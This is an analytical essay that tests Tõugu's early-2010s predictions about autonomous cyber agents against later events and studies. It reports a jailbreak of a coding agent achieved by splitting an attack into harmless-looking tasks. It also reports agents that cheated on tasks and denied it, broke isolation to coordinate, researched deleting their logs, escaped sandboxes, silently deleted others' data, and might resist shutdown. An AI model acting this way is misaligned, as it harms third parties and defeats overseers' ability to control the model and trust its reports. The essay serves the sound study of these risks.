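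Grammar is enough to predict that a noun will follow "the administrator disconnected the infected", but predicting "computer" rather than "sandwich" takes some grasp of what administrators do and what can be infected. Over billions of sentences, a model keeps reducing its prediction error most efficiently by picking up facts and concepts that apply in many places.

Language models learned to translate as a by-product of their training. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model it released in 2019, on text from about eight million web pages, after removing pages that were not in English. About 10 megabytes of French remained. Radford, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) that GPT-2 could nonetheless translate French into English, though far less well than the best specialised systems. Translation improved quickly in larger models trained the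 same way.

By then, another method had produced good general translation. In 2016 Google began moving its translation service to neural nets trained on sentences paired with human translations. Tõugu was right that translation requires broad knowledge, but neither Google's system nor GPT-2 was AGI, so he was wrong to conclude that only AGI could supply that knowledge.

There were some signs of this before Tõugu's talk. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had shown in 2003 that a neural net trained to predict the next word learns to represent words with similar uses in similar ways. In December 2011, six months before the talk, Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford released *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They had trained a network on ten million unlabelled images, and parts of it came to respond selectively to human faces and to cats. This was far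 from a general understanding of the world, and many AI researchers were as sceptical as Tõugu in 2012.

The mistake does little to weaken his warnings, because he deliberately based them on more modest assumptions. If anything, it made his timetable too slow. He described planning as the hard part of building an agent under the belief-desire-intention model, but language models turned out to be able to plan from a description of the goal.

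### Attackers and new AI

Tõugu warned in 2011 that attackers might use a new level of AI as soon as it became available. This was a fairly safe prediction, since criminals had already automated much of their work with botnets. It is also hard to test, because attackers seldom publish their methods.

For several years, there was little public evidence of AI being used in attacks. In a survey at the Black Hat security conference in 2017, 62% of attendees expected the first AI-enhanced attack within 12 months. Loaiza and colleagues quote a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and others, which said that publicly known offensive uses of AI had so far been limited to experiments by "white hat" researchers, who look for weaknesses in order to fix them. In one of the more ingenious experiments, a program learned to alter malware until antivirus software no longer recognised it. Criminals may have been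 doing similar things unnoticed, but the public evidence suggests they were slow to adopt AI, as cheaper methods still worked.

The delay was much shorter once AI could carry out long tasks by itself. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, released its programming agent Claude Code as a preview in February 2025. In mid-September it detected a group using Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic described the operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

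According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The human operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. The operators had got around its safeguards by dividing the attack into harmless-looking tasks and by claiming to work for a security firm testing defences. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had discovered, so the operators had to check its results.

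The system that attackers used in 2025 was close to the planning agent Tõugu had predicted in his Bergen abstract, *Emerging Threats in Cyber Space*. He had imagined malware that carried its intelligence with it, but the attackers directed a commercial service that ran on Anthropic's computers, so the company could notice them and close their accounts.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It offered the model to selected organisations to give them a head start in securing their own software. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but was less sure that Mythos was much better in practice at finding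 them.

If the trend held, other developers' models would reach the same level by late 2026. Tõugu's advice that defenders should have better AI than their opponents does not cover how long such a lead might last. Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June 2026, about two months after it restricted Mythos. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, so the public did not get all of its abilities.

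## Whether autonomous cyber agents can be kept under control

Tõugu scattered his 2012 argument about control over several pages of examples and remedies. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Commanders give an agent general goals, and the agent works out its own specific goals and plans.
2. This freedom makes its behaviour hard to predict.
3. Nobody can verify its behaviour for every situation it may meet.
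4. Groups of agents are harder still to watch, and may form coalitions that nobody ordered.

Tõugu concluded that software becomes harder to control as it becomes more intelligent, and that strict limits help but do not guarantee safety. Later work mostly supports the four premises, but the conclusion about intelligence is more doubtful.

In the paper's abstract, published in NATO CCD COE's 2012 proceedings, Tõugu wrote that designers must "guarantee" control over cyber weapons "under any circumstances", but in the next sentence he called it practically impossible to verify that intelligent ones are safe. Taken literally, these two claims would rule out building intelligent cyber weapons. In his closing remarks, however, he asked designers only to be "very cautious" about guaranteeing control.

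### Goals that agents choose for themselves

In 2012 Tõugu forecast that agents would choose their own specific goals. The NATO group that designed AICA, the autonomous defence agent, made this a requirement. The group's chairman, Kott, explains in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (2023) that human defenders are too scarce and too slow to protect every vehicle and robot, and that malware may cut or fake the agent's link to them. An AICA therefore receives a mission with goals and constraints and makes its own plans. If it has no time to plan, it uses simple rules that tie a condition to an action. The design also has a component for modifying goals, an ability close to the one that caused the trouble in Tõugu's story of 2045.

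The group's chairman, Kott, also agreed with Tõugu that the behavior of such agents is hard to predict. In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018), he expected a battlefield where agents have "a mind of their own" and do things that people may find inexplicable.

An agent can make unpredictable choices and still be under control. Few people can predict a strong chess program's next move, but the rules of the game restrict it to legal moves. Owners could control an unpredictable agent if they could restrict it in the same way, but there is no agreed list of permitted actions on a computer network.

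Tõugu attributed an agent's bad choices to mistakes in understanding a command, judging its situation or setting its priorities. The abstract of his follow-up paper, *Situation awareness and control errors of cyber weapons* (2013), mentions only the first two. Eshelman and Derrick's *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?* (2015), written for an American military journal, described a danger that requires no mistake. It cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, as Tõugu had, but took this point from the researcher Stephen Omohundro.

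Omohundro had argued that some subgoals are useful for almost any goal. An agent will usually do better if it saves resources, protects the ones it has, acquires more and looks for new ways to act. Without special precautions, it will also resist being switched off, since it could not reach its goal afterwards. Eshelman and Derrick give the example of an agent that shuts down a power grid people need because the agent does not need it at the moment, which could happen even if the agent understood its orders.

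Eshelman and Derrick also warn against ascribing human emotions or hostile intent to machines. They point out that past malware did great damage with only the simple goals its makers had given it. Their warning seems to criticise writers like Tõugu, who described agents with emotions, although by "emotions" he meant rules for setting priorities, and he had himself warned against applying the laws of human behaviour to agents. His story of 2045 is less careful, because its agents have consciousness and "their own desires". "Desires" was a technical term for him, but the story is easy to read as one about a rebellion.

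Recent tests suggest that misread commands are not the main problem. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave leading models a series of cybersecurity tasks without prompting them to cheat. It defined cheating as any action that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI used another language model to search the records for cheating. This monitor may have missed cases, so the results are lower bounds.

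The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports, from the models' reasoning, that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but then carried them out, and that Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions. Tõugu proposed a simple, verified command language to prevent misread commands. It would not have helped here, because both models had understood the rules.

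### What a proof can cover

When Tõugu wrote that nobody could prove an intelligent cyber weapon safe, mathematical proofs about ordinary software existed but took a great deal of work. The best-known case was seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's other programs). Its verification in 2009 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

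For decades, human effort was the main limit on such proofs. But even if they took no effort, they would not settle Tõugu's point, which was about how an agent will behave.

Proofs about ordinary software are possible because the code is fixed and the property is exact. A typical property is that a program never makes a memory error, such as writing outside the space set aside for its data. Imagine a routine that copies messages into a space of 100 bytes, and first checks that each message fits. The claim to prove is:

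for every message *x*, if the routine copies *x*, then length(*x*) ≤ 100.

Nobody has to try every message, because the check inside the routine settles all the cases at once. A comparable claim about an agent would be:

for every environment *e*, the actions that the agent takes in *e* do no harm.

To prove this, someone would need an exact description of the possible environments and an exact definition of harm. Suppose the imaginary agent guarding an office network must never disconnect a computer that somebody urgently needs. Its code contains no list of such computers, because which ones are needed depends on what people in the office are doing that day. If the agent runs on a language model, its choices also come from billions of learned numbers, and there is no simple check that a proof could build on. An agent that keeps learning, as an AICA does, may also come to behave differently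 from the version its designers verified.

Even for ordinary software, a proof covers only the properties someone specified, so a program can be free of memory errors and still do something disastrous. Ko (2020) says in *Cyber Autonomy* that formal verification to international standards minimises risks at best, and points to the fatal Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which cockpit software repeatedly forced the nose down.

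Designers can prove more about limits they enforce from outside the agent. A small gatekeeper program, for example, could pass on an agent's commands only if they appear on a permitted list. Any proof about the gatekeeper would hold no matter how clever the agent was. Tõugu thought it impossible to verify that agents keep to their constraints, but that is too pessimistic for constraints of this kind.

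Still, a series of permitted commands can be harmful in combination. The gatekeeper also depends on a computer that works as its designers assumed, but the AICA group assumes that malware has already got into the computers its agents defend.

### Coalitions that nobody ordered

The closest real case to Tõugu's unwanted coalition came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had managed to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, as part of a wider effort to fool it.

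Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some gathered information for the others at the risk of failing their own task. They also did extensive research on how to falsify or delete the records of their actions.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another safety organisation to OpenAI for a total of six days. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, which excluded earlier incidents during training.

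These agents all belonged to one company, so establishing who owned them did not require diplomacy, as it did in the 2045 story. But the case was worse than Tõugu had expected in another way. He had expected coalitions to form among agents that had too much autonomy and that their owners had designed to work together, whereas OpenAI had intended its agents to have no contact at all.

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without planning it together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, some of which had passed an automatic check by cheating. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

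The cheating also carried over to new problems. When the new problem had an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid studied cheating on tasks, which is very different from cyber war. But if the result also holds there, commanders could not reliably predict how a group will behave by testing each agent alone, and they might catch a bad agent too late to stop its behaviour from spreading.

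The AICA group was more hopeful about unplanned group behaviour. Theron and colleagues called it "an interesting feature" in 2018, because cooperating agents can produce results that are hard to predict and that may disturb enemy software. Unpredictability can help defenders, since an attacker who can predict what they will do can plan around them. But Theron and colleagues also wanted the group as a whole to be safe, trustworthy and reliable, which is possible only if the unpredictability stays within limits. Patrolling a network in an unpredictable order does its owner no harm, but choosing unpredictably which systems to shut down may do a great deal. Kott's 2023 overview treats such behaviour more soberly, as something that designers of a multi-agent system must deal with.

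### Emergency measures and human supervisors

AICA has many of the safeguards that Tõugu wanted. The agent may delete or quarantine software only under set rules, and only on the computer where it resides. It may copy itself to another computer only in exceptional cases and within a friendly network. Kott stresses this because people might otherwise take AICA for a "good virus", a defensive program that spreads by itself. Tõugu had mentioned press reports that Japan was developing one.

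In difficulty, an AICA should call a human controller, move elsewhere or switch to a fail-safe mode. It should destroy itself only when it has no other option. Tõugu had suggested that any agent that received no commands for some time should destroy itself. That would defeat the purpose of an AICA, which has to work when communications fail, and an enemy could make the defending agents destroy themselves just by jamming their radio links.

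Remote control has the same weakness. Kott and colleagues want a controller to be able to observe, direct and modify the agent, but accept that this will often be impossible. AICAs must also hide from malware and defend themselves against it, which may make them harder for their owners to watch and stop.

Kott's 2023 overview describes AICA as "a robot that, by necessity, must be given a chain saw". Nothing can guarantee that the agent will not break the computer it is defending. Users have to weigh that risk against what they would lose if the agent did nothing.

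Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defensive action has a 5% chance of disabling a vehicle's computer, a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 5. If the agent does nothing, the attack has a 50% chance of causing a loss of 40, so the expected loss is 20 and the agent should act. The calculation is less reassuring when a thousand vehicles run the same agent, because one false alarm could disable all of them on the same day, which is far worse than occasional failures spread over years.

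Kott doubts that a human supervisor who can intervene during an attack would help. He compares the supervisor to a passenger in a self-driving car when a pedestrian steps into the road. The passenger, out of practice and perhaps not paying attention, will probably do worse than the car. Human intervention is even less likely to help in cyber defence, because events move too fast and there is too much data for people to handle. He would rather people shape the agent beforehand, through its goals, training data and tests, and later adjust its goals and constraints without hurry. Ko similarly describes cyber autonomy as a partnership in which people supply the strategy and machines supply the speed and scale.

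The comparison with driving is a good argument against a person taking direct control during a fight between programs, but a weaker one against a veto, because someone who cannot direct the fight may still have time to refuse a single drastic step. Kott's 2018 article allowed for such a veto. It predicted that direct control would survive, if at all, in decisions about whether to take a specific destructive action.

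Kott expects people to trust AICA only gradually, as they see its actions and its explanations for them. This is sensible, but it depends on the explanations being true, and most of the models AISI tested would not admit to cheating. A good record in quiet times is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave when an enemy is trying to mislead it.

### Whether more intelligence makes control harder

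Tõugu's premises are mostly about how much freedom agents have, but his conclusion is about how intelligent they are. A highly intelligent program that can only print chess moves is easy to control, but Stuxnet, which was much less intelligent, spread further than its makers seem to have intended. Tõugu's 2045 story suggests that intelligence and freedom are connected because people find it convenient to give capable agents more freedom. Capable agents can also find more ways to reach a goal, including some that nobody thought to forbid.

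The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, allows a partial test. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. More capable models therefore don't necessarily behave worse. But Astra's low rate doesn't show that it was easy to control, since OpenAI may have had to work hard to achieve it.

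*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. Tõugu worried about this kind of mistake, but the setting was much less hostile than a cyber conflict. Gray Swan separately tests resistance to hidden hostile instructions. A model might also recognise a test and behave better in it than in real use.

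Even if each agent is unlikely to cheat, the chance that at least one does grows with the number of agents. If each of 100 agents does one task and independently has a 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Vaid's results suggest that the agents would not act independently if they could see one another's work.

A cheating rate also does not measure how much harm each case does. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that more capable models could cause worse consequences even at the same rate, because they could find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. It does not count the tasks that went well, so it cannot show whether such behaviour is becoming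 more common.

Some of these failures have already affected outsiders. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, August 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI's tests. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that agents from both companies had also reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Tõugu's claim that strict limits help but do not guarantee safety therefore has better support than his claim about intelligence.
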